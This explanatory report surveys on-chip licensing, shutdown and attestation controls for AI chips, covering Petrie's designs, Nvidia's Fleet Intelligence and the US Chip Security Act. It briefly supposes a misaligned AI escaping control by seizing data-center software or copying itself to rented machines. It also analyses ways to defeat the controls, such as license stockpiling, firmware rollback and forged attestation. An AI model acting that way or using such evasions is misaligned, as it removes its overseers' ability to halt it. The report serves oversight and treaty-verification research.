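# On-Chip Shutdown and Licensing of AI Chips: Halting a Misaligned AI, Enforcing Treaties, and the Risk of Attack

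## What on-chip controls are and what they are meant to stop

On-chip controls are functions in the hardware or firmware of an AI chip that report, limit or stop its use. The research literature mostly calls them hardware-enabled mechanisms. Supporters want to use them to halt an AI system that has escaped its developers' control and to enforce agreements between states to limit AI development. At the end of 2026, existing measures fall far short of both aims. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has announced that some foreign customers must show where their chips are, and the US Congress is close to passing a law on the same subject, but neither measure can switch a chip off.

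### Firmware, signing keys and secure boot

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. The usual example in the literature is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of such chips working together in a data center. Each chip runs firmware, the low-level software that starts it and governs how it operates. Anyone who could replace the firmware with their own version could undo almost any restriction written into it, so chip makers cryptographically sign it.

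Signing uses a pair of numbers. The maker keeps a signing key *sk* secret and publishes a matching public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the maker computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). A chip that holds the public key computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns true only if *sk* produced σ and nobody has altered *m* since. A thief who takes the chip apart and reads *pk* cannot use it to forge a signature. A key holder is a person, company, regulator or state that controls a signing key. Designers can also make the chip require signatures from several key holders before it acts, and the number required is the quorum.

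Secure boot lets a chip run only firmware that its maker has signed. When the chip powers on, it runs a short program that the factory has fixed permanently in the silicon. This program checks the firmware's signature against a key that is also fixed in the silicon, and passes control to the firmware only if the check succeeds. The H100 already uses secure boot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes its chain of checks, which starts from keys fused onto the chip at manufacture.

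An owner could still reinstall a saved copy of firmware from before the maker added a control, because the old firmware's signature is genuine. To prevent this, the chip needs to record the lowest version it may accept in memory that can only count upward. A "covered chip" here means one that has a working on-chip control and that nobody can return to a version without it.

### Licenses, stop commands and attestation

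An expiring license is a signed permission for a fixed amount of chip use. When that amount runs out, the chip stops or slows until it receives a new license. A stop command is a signed instruction for a working chip to stop. If no new message arrives, a chip on an expiring license stops or slows once the license runs out, while a chip that depends on a stop command keeps running.

Workload attestation is signed evidence from a chip about the firmware, software or computation it is running. An outsider can check this evidence without trusting the owner's account and, at least in principle, without seeing the owner's data or model. Attestation does not itself stop a chip from running anything.

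*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, describes one way to combine these controls. The report, published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would check that the firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where the rules require a license, that the chip has a current one. If a check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. Attestation would provide information about what a chip is doing, and owners would have a reason to keep providing it because a regulator could decline to renew the license of anyone who refused a legally required check.

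Any on-chip control can fail in two ways. A failed shutdown leaves a chip running when the authority meant it to stop, while a false shutdown stops a chip that its legitimate authority meant to keep running. Making one less likely often makes the other more likely. For example, a license that lasts an hour leaves a runaway system little time to operate, but an hour's outage at the licensing authority can then stop every chip that depends on it.

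### The two dangers

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the concern here is one that resists or escapes their control. A developer can ordinarily stop a model by ending the program or cutting the power, but only if the developer knows which machines the model is on and still controls them. Both methods might fail if the model had taken over the data center's management software or copied itself to rented machines in another country. The model would still need chips to run on, so a control that sits beneath the operating system and is operated with a key the data center does not hold might still work.

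The other danger is a race to develop AI. Two states might each prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but fear slowing down alone most of all. Neither can rely on the other's promise to slow down, because a state that meant to cheat would make the same promise. Evidence of a slowdown would help, but outside observers can see little of AI training. They can detect a large data center by its power use, but as Ansari notes, they cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling from power readings alone. Companies face much the same problem with one another.

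Shutting down a misaligned AI in an emergency and enforcing an agreement between states both require a reliable way to stop computation. Attestation can expose a violation of an agreement but cannot end it, and a state caught cheating may continue openly. It would gain less by cheating if refusing it licenses would halt its chips. Building one mechanism for both purposes is therefore appealing.

Halting a misaligned AI and enforcing an agreement involve different adversaries, so a control that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for the other. A misaligned AI is software running on the chips, and it can act through any accounts and people it can use, but the chips' owner usually wants the shutdown to work. Under an agreement, the adversary may be the owner, who has the chips in a locked building, years to study them, and perhaps a national laboratory to do it in.

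### Where the idea came from

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out an early version in 2023, intended for verification. As Ansari summarizes the scheme, firmware on the chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of each one. Inspectors would later take logs from a sample of chips and check whether they matched the developer's account of what it had trained. The chip would only keep records, and governments would handle any punishment.

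The CNAS report of January 2024, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, added a way to stop chips from working. They argued first that this would help enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions, and a chip that needs a periodically renewed license is worth less to a smuggler. They saw international agreements on AI as a later application. They thought much of the necessary technology was already in commercial use. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorized applications off the iPhone, Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and makers of multiplayer games use them to combat cheating. They estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps in 18 months to four years. They also proposed mandating the features early and leaving them dormant until needed,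 which would save time in a crisis but would install the shutdown mechanism before anyone had settled who may use it.

In the same year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, described offline licensing, which cuts a chip to 1 percent of its computing performance when its license expires. They compared it to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. They also proposed limiting fast connections to a pre-approved set of chips, to stop anyone from secretly assembling a larger cluster. In 2025, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a more ambitious plan for a global "pause button" that combined offline licensing, caps on computation and a registry of chips.

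### Checking where a chip is

The control closest to use today establishes where a chip is, but does not license or stop anything. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time *t*. The chip can be no farther away than *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. Singapore and Shanghai are about 3,800 km apart, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, and nearly 40 over optical fiber, where light is about a third slower. A chip in Singapore could answer in a few milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but nobody can make it look nearer without copying its secret key into another machine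 close to the landmark. Delays in networks and in signing make the result less precise, and each unexplained millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance.

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, whose figures Ansari cites, estimated that the method would need only several dozen landmarks, which would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run over several years. They thought the H100 already had hardware that could give the signed replies.

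### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring tool for customers with many chips. According to Nvidia's technical description, the customer installs a small open-source program on the servers that house the chips. The program reads temperature, power draw, errors and similar data and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs, without changing anything on the machine. It also performs a basic form of attestation. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, and it works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

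If a chip passes the check, the customer knows that its firmware is genuine. A treaty inspector would want to know which model the chip is training, but the check doesn't show that. Nvidia also says that the software contains no kill switch, according to Wccftech.

Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers on November 30, 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about chips that had reached China. "Neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI, will have to use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department audits them. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites in person after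 delivery.

It is less clear how the tool locates a chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a combination of server data and communication delay, which would resemble the landmark method. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not disclosed its exact method or when the requirement takes effect. Without knowing the method, outsiders cannot judge how hard the check would be to fool.

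### The Chip Security Act and the Foster proposal

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop buyers abroad from diverting AI chips to China. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or monitor inventory. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

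*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which counts periodic on-site audits as a chip security mechanism, along with software, firmware and hardware measures. The Commerce Department would choose among them and would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques already feasible on the day of enactment. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced and that a smuggler with notice can hide the evidence before the auditors arrive. The feasibility clause matters more for on-chip controls, because a rule limited to what chip makers can already do when it becomes law is unlikely to produce new chip hardware.

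In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called even the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Two and a half weeks later, Nvidia made a location tool compulsory for its own customers, which makes it hard for the company to argue that tracking is infeasible.

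The bill has not yet become law. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, leaders in both chambers agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on December 3, 2026. The sources said the bill had changed little. At that point, the final text had not been published and Congress had not voted, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

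If it passes, the government will be better able to find out that a chip is not where it should be, but will gain no new power to disable it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring licenses to operate advanced processors, with each processor verifying its license before it connects. That bill would bring the central proposal of the CNAS report before Congress.

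### How ready the controls are

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, including some on-chip controls. The ratings are his own judgments based on published work, and where sources disagreed he took the more cautious view.

| Ansari's rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, export controls, coarse power monitoring |
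| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by signal delay, chip registries, attestation that builds on existing commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Licenses enforced by the chip, hardware off-switches, metering of computation on the chip, workload attestation fit for a regulator |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear path to a product | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

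Ansari then asked which of these mechanisms each kind of regulation would need. A government regulating domestic companies can do a great deal with cloud providers' records and identity checks, which exist or nearly do. A treaty among many states would rely on metering, proof of what a developer has trained, and hardware off-switches. Ansari concluded that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. Neither of the main designs for metering and off-switches had been fabricated, let alone tested against physical attack.

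The conclusion is a little stronger than his ratings support. He also counts physical inspection, power monitoring and chip registries among the mechanisms that suit a treaty, and those are ready or nearly ready. States that wanted an agreement soon could count chips and send inspectors into data centers, but they could not yet see from outside what the chips are computing or stop the chips remotely.

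That will take years to change. Ansari, citing Aarne and colleagues, estimates 18 months to four years for development and another four years for covered chips to spread widely enough to matter. On these figures, work begun at the start of 2027 would put the controls into wide use between mid-2032 and 2035. The leverage to impose such features on every advanced chip depends on a handful of manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and Ansari expects it to erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one.

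## Stopping a chip with an expiring license or a stop command

Anyone designing an off-switch has to choose between a stop command and an expiring license. The best-developed proposals all use licenses, mainly because the chips an authority would most want to stop are often the hardest to reach with a command.

A stop command has to reach the chip and stay in force. The authority has to know that the chip exists and have an address for it. The message has to cross the owner's network and pass through the server that houses the chip, where hostile software could delete it. The chip then has to record the stop in memory that survives a loss of power, or the owner could undo it by switching the chip off and on again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (James Petrie, 2025) points out that nobody has a reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown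 place. Smuggled chips could fit that description, as could chips in a secret data center built to evade a treaty.

An expiring license works on such chips because the owner has to get a message through to keep them running. Disconnecting a chip from the network blocks a stop command, but it also prevents a licensed chip from renewing its license. Petrie calls this kind of license a deadman's switch, after the control that a train driver must keep holding to keep the train moving.

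The owner can renew a license without a live connection, because the chip checks the authority's signature itself and someone can carry the new license into the building on a storage device. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes licenses that a chip verifies offline and that the owner renews whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) also allows delivery on physical media in its plan for a global pause button.

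A stop command can take effect within seconds, whereas a licensed chip runs until its allowance is gone. Stop commands also require nothing from owners in normal times, and chips keep working through a network failure or an outage at the authority. An authority could use both methods, sending a command to the chips it can reach and letting the other chips' licenses run out. Petrie's designs contain no stop command, so how quickly they can stop a chip depends entirely on how much licensed time it holds.

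### Petrie's firmware design

In January 2024 CNAS suggested that chip makers could use a firmware update to add an early form of operating license to exported chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to do this. Petrie wanted the simplest lock that a chip maker could ship within a year, ideally to chips customers already owned, and he accepted that someone who could tamper with the hardware might get around it.

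The license in this design is a small file with three fields:

- the identity of the one chip it is for
- a license number
- an allowance, measured in clock cycles

The regulator signs all three together. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a processor's work. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 of them. If the chip runs at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, the license lasts

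10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days,

which is about a week.

When the chip starts, secure boot first confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then does the following:

1. It looks in the chip's permanent memory for a license and makes four checks. The identity on the license must match the chip, the license number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be sensible (a negative number, for example, fails), and the signature must verify against the regulator's public key.
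2. If no license passes, the chip reports that it needs one and performs no computation until it gets it.
3. If a license passes, the chip writes the license number into permanent memory and then adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and returns to step 1.

Checking the chip's identity stops an owner from using one license on thousands of chips, and checking the license number stops the owner from reusing it on the same chip forever. In step 3 the chip records the number before it grants the allowance, so an owner cannot cut the power between the two and reuse the license. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the chip maker signs, so secure boot would reject the firmware if an owner swapped in a different key.

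Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track how long a chip is in use, which is easy to write a rule about. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, data sent between chips, and energy as other quantities to meter. Metering data sent between chips would most restrict work spread across many chips, such as training a large model, and might not affect smaller jobs. Petrie only wanted to turn chips on or off, and counting cycles is enough for that.

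A license of this kind has no calendar expiry date. A chip running at half speed would stretch a one-week license to two weeks, although it would do no more computing in that time. A license that the owner stores unused stays valid indefinitely. To add an expiry date, designers would have to give the chip a clock that its owner could not set back.

Switching the chip off erases the time left on its license, so an owner who restarts a chip two days into a one-week license loses about five days of permitted use. To keep the remaining time, the chip would need memory that only it could rewrite, which is harder to build than a record that can only be added to. Petrie wants chips to hold several licenses at once so that legitimate work does not stop between them, and restarts give owners another reason to ask for spare licenses.

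In Petrie's scheme, a regulator would probably decide who gets licenses instead of the chip maker, because a company might be reluctant to refuse its own customers. The maker could still deliver the signed files from its existing servers. If chips have no outside connection, their owner would collect their identity numbers and send them to the regulator, in the simplest case by email.

### The hardware that the firmware design needs

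Petrie rates two features as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection, and permanent memory that is hard for an attacker to change.

Without rollback protection, an owner could remove the meter by reinstalling earlier firmware. A chip maker can raise the minimum firmware version of new chips at the factory. For chips already in use, the owner has to install the update and raise the minimum, and the regulator needs evidence that the owner has done both. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update where they can, or else make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases. Chip makers could also make it a condition of the warranty. None of this would persuade someone who already holds smuggled chips and has no warranty or export status to lose.

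Firmware flaws create a similar problem. If a chip maker releases a version with a flawed license check, it can fix the flaw in the next version, but an owner can still load the flawed version on any chip whose minimum version is low enough to accept it. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly and raising the minimum again after every fix.

The memory requirement affects how fast the authority can stop a chip. Petrie would record used licenses in the same kind of memory that stores the minimum firmware version. It consists of eFuses, microscopic links that the chip can burn but never restore, so a count kept in them can only go up. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each license burns one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits can use 100 licenses in its lifetime, which at a week each is less than two years. For the chip to last five years, each license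 would have to cover at least 18 days, so the authority would have to wait longer for a shutdown.

If a chip has no suitable memory, Petrie would have it generate a request containing random data each time it starts. The regulator would sign that particular request, so the chip would not need a record of old licenses.

According to Nvidia's product brief, the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that the chip has both essential features, though he could not tell how much protected memory is free. He rates three other features as of medium importance: attestation of the firmware version and license use, duplicate meters that can reveal tampering when their readings differ, and packaging that shows signs of physical interference. Attestation seems more important than that for chips already sold, because without it a regulator would have to inspect a chip to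 learn whether its owner had ever raised the minimum firmware version.

Petrie estimated that a chip maker could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He thought this was probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some gaming chips in 2021, because the firmware would not have to recognize what kind of work the chip was doing. He called the estimate rough because the internal details of AI chips are secret. In April 2026 Ansari still found no working prototype, but this does not refute the estimate, because Petrie assumed that a chip maker would decide to do the work.

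### Thousands of separate locks

The firmware design relies on a few checks, and an attacker with physical access to the chip might need to defeat only one. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the lock across the whole chip by adding thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block checks its own license and controls a small part of the chip's ordinary logic. Some blocks might handle part of the circuitry for addition, and others might route data, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If enough of these parts stop working, the chip produces wrong results and is useless.

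For each license, a block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner sends to the authority. The authority signs the nonce, and the signature serves as the license. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the circuit and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance. The block then subtracts one for every operation it permits and stops the logic it controls when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that has lost power cannot compute until the authority issues a new license.

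The random number does the job of the license number in the earlier design. An old license is worthless because it answers an old request, and the block needs no permanent record of what it has used. A repeat is possible in principle but extremely unlikely. If a million chips each have 10,000 blocks and each block gets two licenses a day for five years, the authority will issue about 3.65 × 10^13 licenses. A new 128-bit number would match one of the earlier ones with a probability of about 3.65 × 10^13 / 2^128, or 10^-25. (Petrie reaches the same result from 1,000 blocks a chip, but his total fits 10,000.)

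Fresh random numbers also make it harder to hoard licenses, because the authority cannot sign a request before it exists. An owner might still build up a large allowance on a running chip by renewing several times in a row, but the authority would have to agree to each renewal, and a power cut would erase the allowance. The disadvantage is that every restart requires an answer from the authority, whereas a chip with the 2024 firmware could restart from a stored license. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection, and backup routes such as satellite links or physical delivery.

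The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors a gate Petrie rounds a whole block up to 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, with its 80 billion transistors, the share is

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

This figure is a share of the chip's transistors. The share of its surface would depend on how tightly designers could pack the blocks. The figure also leaves out the wiring that would carry requests and licenses between the blocks and the outside. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra circuits could complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop a legitimate owner's chips.

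Communication might be a bigger burden than chip area. Petrie estimates that a chip must send out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers, but 10,000 numbers of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes for every renewal. That is still a small file, but the operators of a data center with no outside connection might object to sending out any data they cannot read, in case it carries secrets. The authority would have much more work to do. With a million chips, 10,000 blocks on each and two renewals a day, it would have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second, unless designers found a way to cover many blocks with one signature. Only an automated service could sign that fast, so the signing keys would be in constant use, which makes them harder to guard against theft.

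Petrie would mix several kinds of block on each chip so that one unexpected weakness does not compromise them all. Some could use a counter in permanent memory instead of the random number. Daily licenses over five years would need no more than 2,000 write-once bits. Other blocks could share a secret key with the authority, in case future quantum computers break the usual signature methods.

Petrie also sketches a block that needs no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 secret bits into it and gives the authority a copy. Each license request specifies 50 of the bits at random, and a valid license must contain their correct values. Petrie allows for 100 licenses over five years, enough for monthly renewals and some restarts. By then an eavesdropper has seen up to 5,000 bits, or half the secret, and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request. That would take about 2^25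 attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt a second. This estimate assumes that the request stays the same while the attacker guesses. If each wrong answer triggered a new request, some requests would specify mostly bits the attacker already knew, and the average chance of success would rise to (3/4)^50 per attempt, or one in 1.8 million. An attack would then take about three to six weeks at a second or two per attempt, so the block would need a larger secret or longer delays between attempts.

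Ansari's main criticism of the design is that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof barrier around them. The main alternative is a separate "guarantee processor" inside a protected enclosure, which is easier to shield but could fail all at once. Petrie's blocks would also require a new generation of chips, which would then have to replace the chips in use, and he expects that to take years.

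### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Under RAND's offline licensing, an expired license leaves the chip with 1 percent of its performance. A job that needs a month at full speed would then take more than eight years, so training a large model would nearly halt. A legitimate owner whose renewal arrived late might still be able to save work in progress.

At 1 percent of full speed, 100,000 chips still do as much work as 1,000 chips at full speed. That would be too little to train a leading model in a useful time, but it could be enough to keep copies of an existing one running. RAND's fallback is therefore better suited to limiting training than to stopping a particular model in an emergency.

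Designers could also choose which functions to restrict. O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into the license, the meter and the "throttling action", meaning whatever the chip does when it has no valid license. This action might reduce or remove just one capability, such as memory transfers, or all of them at once. They say researchers still need to find out how owners could get around throttling on current chips.

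*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a switch for the whole chip is too drastic, because some threats do not require a complete halt and because it would also stop other users' work on the same system. It proposes hardware that can slow AI work by degrees. The point about other users is a good one for routine enforcement, because cloud companies rent the same machines to many customers, and a regulator that could only shut down everything might hesitate to act. But with gradual control, someone has to decide how much to slow the chip, and that could take too long in an emergency.

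### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold processors that include part of this mechanism. Its On Demand program, first called Software Defined Silicon, let owners of some Xeon server processors buy a license to turn on features already built into the chip. Customers could pay once to enable a feature permanently or pay based on use, according to Tom's Hardware.

The installation procedure closely resembles Petrie's scheme. According to Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand*, the owner of a Lenovo server read the processor's identity number and entered it on a website with the server's details, and the website generated an activation key for that processor. An owner with several keys had to install them in the order they were acquired. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand Troubleshooting* lists error messages for three problems that Petrie anticipated: a key has an invalid processor number, the processor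 already has the license, or the processor has run out of memory for licenses.

Intel's processors could also measure and report their use. Intel (2022) describes a counter that records how long the processor has had power and never decreases, along with separate counters for individual features. An outside party could authenticate the licensing hardware and check its records of licenses and use. Intel therefore combined signed licenses, each tied to a single chip, with a meter and attestation of both in a commercial product.

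It did so under much easier conditions than a regulator or a treaty body would face. On Demand controlled optional extras on a processor that worked without them, so if the licensing had a fault, the customer would lose only a feature. Someone who broke the lock would get free use of an accelerator, which hardly justifies months in a laboratory with expensive equipment. A state would have a stronger motive to break the lock on its AI chips, because it could then escape an international agreement.

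Intel has also ended On Demand. It archived the program's public software repository on November 10, 2025, and no longer plans to support it, TechSpot reports. Ansari's survey, published five months later, still described On Demand as commercially viable in its summary of RAND's comparison. The program shows that a chip maker can build and sell the basic parts of a licensing system. It is weaker evidence that customers will accept one, and it provides little evidence on whether the lock would hold against a determined owner.

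### How long a large number of chips takes to stop

Suppose that every chip has a license of length *L*, that renewal dates are spread evenly, and that nobody has a spare. When the authority stops issuing renewals, some chips have just renewed and others are about to run out. After *t* days the share still running is

*R*(*t*) = 1 − *t*/*L*, for *t* between 0 and *L*.

With one-week licenses, half the chips are still running after three and a half days and none after seven. The average chip runs for another half a license period (*L*/2), so the remaining computing equals what all the chips together would do in that time.

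Stockpiling delays this by *L* days for each spare license. If each chip has *k* unused licenses in addition to the one it is using, no chip stops until *kL* days have passed. The share still running then falls to zero over the next *L* days, and the last chip stops after (*k* + 1)*L* days.

| License length | Half stopped, no spares | All stopped, no spares | All stopped, one spare each | All stopped, four spares each |
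|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 14 days | 35 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days | 150 days |

In practice, owners need some spare license time, because an owner who waited until a license ran out before requesting a renewal would lose working time every week. If owners renew one day early and keep the unused day, no chip stops on the first day of an emergency, and the last chip on a one-week license stops on the eighth day.

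Petrie would counter stockpiling by making owners show, through attestation, that a chip has used its licenses before the regulator issues more. License numbers make this easy to check. If the regulator has issued licenses up to number 12 and the chip attests that it last used number 10, two are outstanding. The regulator can refuse to issue another until the chip has used those two, so it can set *k* itself as long as it can trust the attestation. With the 2025 design, the regulator would only have to count the renewals it had granted since the chip last lost power.

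The formula describes a large population of chips, and a single data center may behave differently. If a training run uses 10,000 chips whose one-week licenses expire at evenly spaced times, about one chip will stop every minute once renewals end. A run that depends on all its chips would be disrupted almost at once, though its operators could regroup the remaining chips and continue at a smaller scale. Copies of a finished model that each need only a few chips could keep working until the last licenses expired. An owner could also arrange for all the licenses in a building to expire together. The chips there would then run at full capacity until they all stopped at once, anywhere from minutes to a full *L* after renewals ended. Someone who expected a shutdown could renew the whole building just beforehand to get nearly the full *L*.

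Chips without the control keep running after licenses expire. If a share *c* of all AI chips is covered, the share still running after *t* days is 1 − *ct*/*L*, and it stays at 1 − *c* once every license has expired. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges that older chips will remain in use during a long transition, but argues that governing new chips is enough because the uncovered share shrinks as they spread. That argument is reasonable for limiting future training, which tends to need large numbers of the newest chips, but it is less reassuring in an emergency, when a model that can run on older hardware could move to chips that no license controls. With 80 percent coverage, a fifth of the world's AI chips would still be available to the model after the last license expired, however long the licenses lasted.

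## How a chip proves what it is running

The licenses in Petrie's firmware design treat all work alike. A regulator that wants to permit a hospital's image analysis but stop a secret training run needs to know which of the two a chip is doing, and it cannot simply take the owner's word. Workload attestation could provide the evidence. An owner might have to prove three things, listed here from easiest to hardest:

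- The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware.
- It has done a stated amount of computation.
- The computation was of a permitted kind.

AI chips on sale today can prove that they are genuine. They can also count their own work, but a regulator could not rely on the count if the owner were dishonest. Evidence about what kind of work a chip is doing comes mostly from the server around it, and researchers have shown that someone with physical access to the server can forge this evidence.

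### A challenge and a signed answer

Suppose a regulator has approved version 7 of a program that uses a particular AI model to answer customers' questions. The program contains a fingerprint of that model and will not load any other model. A data center owner says version 7 is running on one of its H100s, and the regulator's computer, called the verifier, has to check this from another city.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) is Nvidia's own account of how the chip responds to such a check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces together an independent account from scattered documents and experiments with Nvidia's driver. The two accounts agree on the main steps.

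The procedure starts at the factory, where Nvidia burns a private identity key into fuses on each H100. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and, according to Nertney, destroys all its own copies of the private one. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

The other ingredient is the hash, a short number computed from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The exchange then runs as follows:

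1. When the chip starts, it measures itself, which means that it computes hashes of its firmware and settings. It also generates a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key.
2. The verifier picks a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip puts this number into a report, along with 64 measurements and the versions of its firmware and driver. It signs the report with the attestation key and sends it back.
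4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved values that Nvidia signs and publishes for each version.

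If *n* is the random number, *v* the version information and *m*₁ to *m*₆₄ the measurements, the chip sends

*r* = (*n*, *v*, *m*₁, …, *m*₆₄) and σ = Sign(*ak*, *r*),

where *ak* is the private attestation key. The verifier accepts the report only if σ is valid, *n* is the number it has just sent, and each measurement is among the approved values for version *v*.

As in Petrie's 2025 design, the random number makes old reports invalid, so the owner cannot save a good report, load different firmware and then send the saved report.

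The verifier has now confirmed that a genuine H100 with approved firmware answered its challenge. It has no information yet about version 7, because the 64 measurements cover the chip's firmware and configuration but not the customer's program.

### Confidential computing

Evidence about the program comes from the server's main processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia's chips can offer confidential computing only alongside an Intel or AMD processor with matching features. Such a processor can set up a confidential virtual machine, whose memory it encrypts and closes off from the owner's operating system and administrators. The processor measures the software in the virtual machine and signs the result. The verifier compares this measurement with the one for version 7 and accepts the owner's claim if the reports from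 both the processor and the AI chip pass.

The AI chip and the virtual machine also agree on a key to encrypt the programs and data they exchange, because the owner controls the wiring between them and could listen in.

Nvidia built the system for customers who rent chips from a data center they don't fully trust. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a customer who hands over secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after both reports pass. If a report fails, the customer keeps the secrets, but the chip still works for anyone else. The owner can also reset the chip into its ordinary mode and run anything on it. So a regulator would need another rule or mechanism to attach consequences to a failed check.

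Timing is another difficulty. According to Nvidia, attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts, so a report from nine in the morning may say nothing about what the chip is doing at noon. A regulator could send challenges at random moments instead. If an owner uses a chip for forbidden work for a fraction *f* of the time, the chance that at least one of *k* independent challenges arrives during that work is

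1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* at 10 percent and one challenge a day for 30 days, the chance is about 96 percent. But the regulator would have to demand an answer within seconds, or the owner would have time to reset the chip, load version 7 and pass.

### Counting the computation

Several laws and proposals depend on how much computation went into a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari points out that regulators still rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

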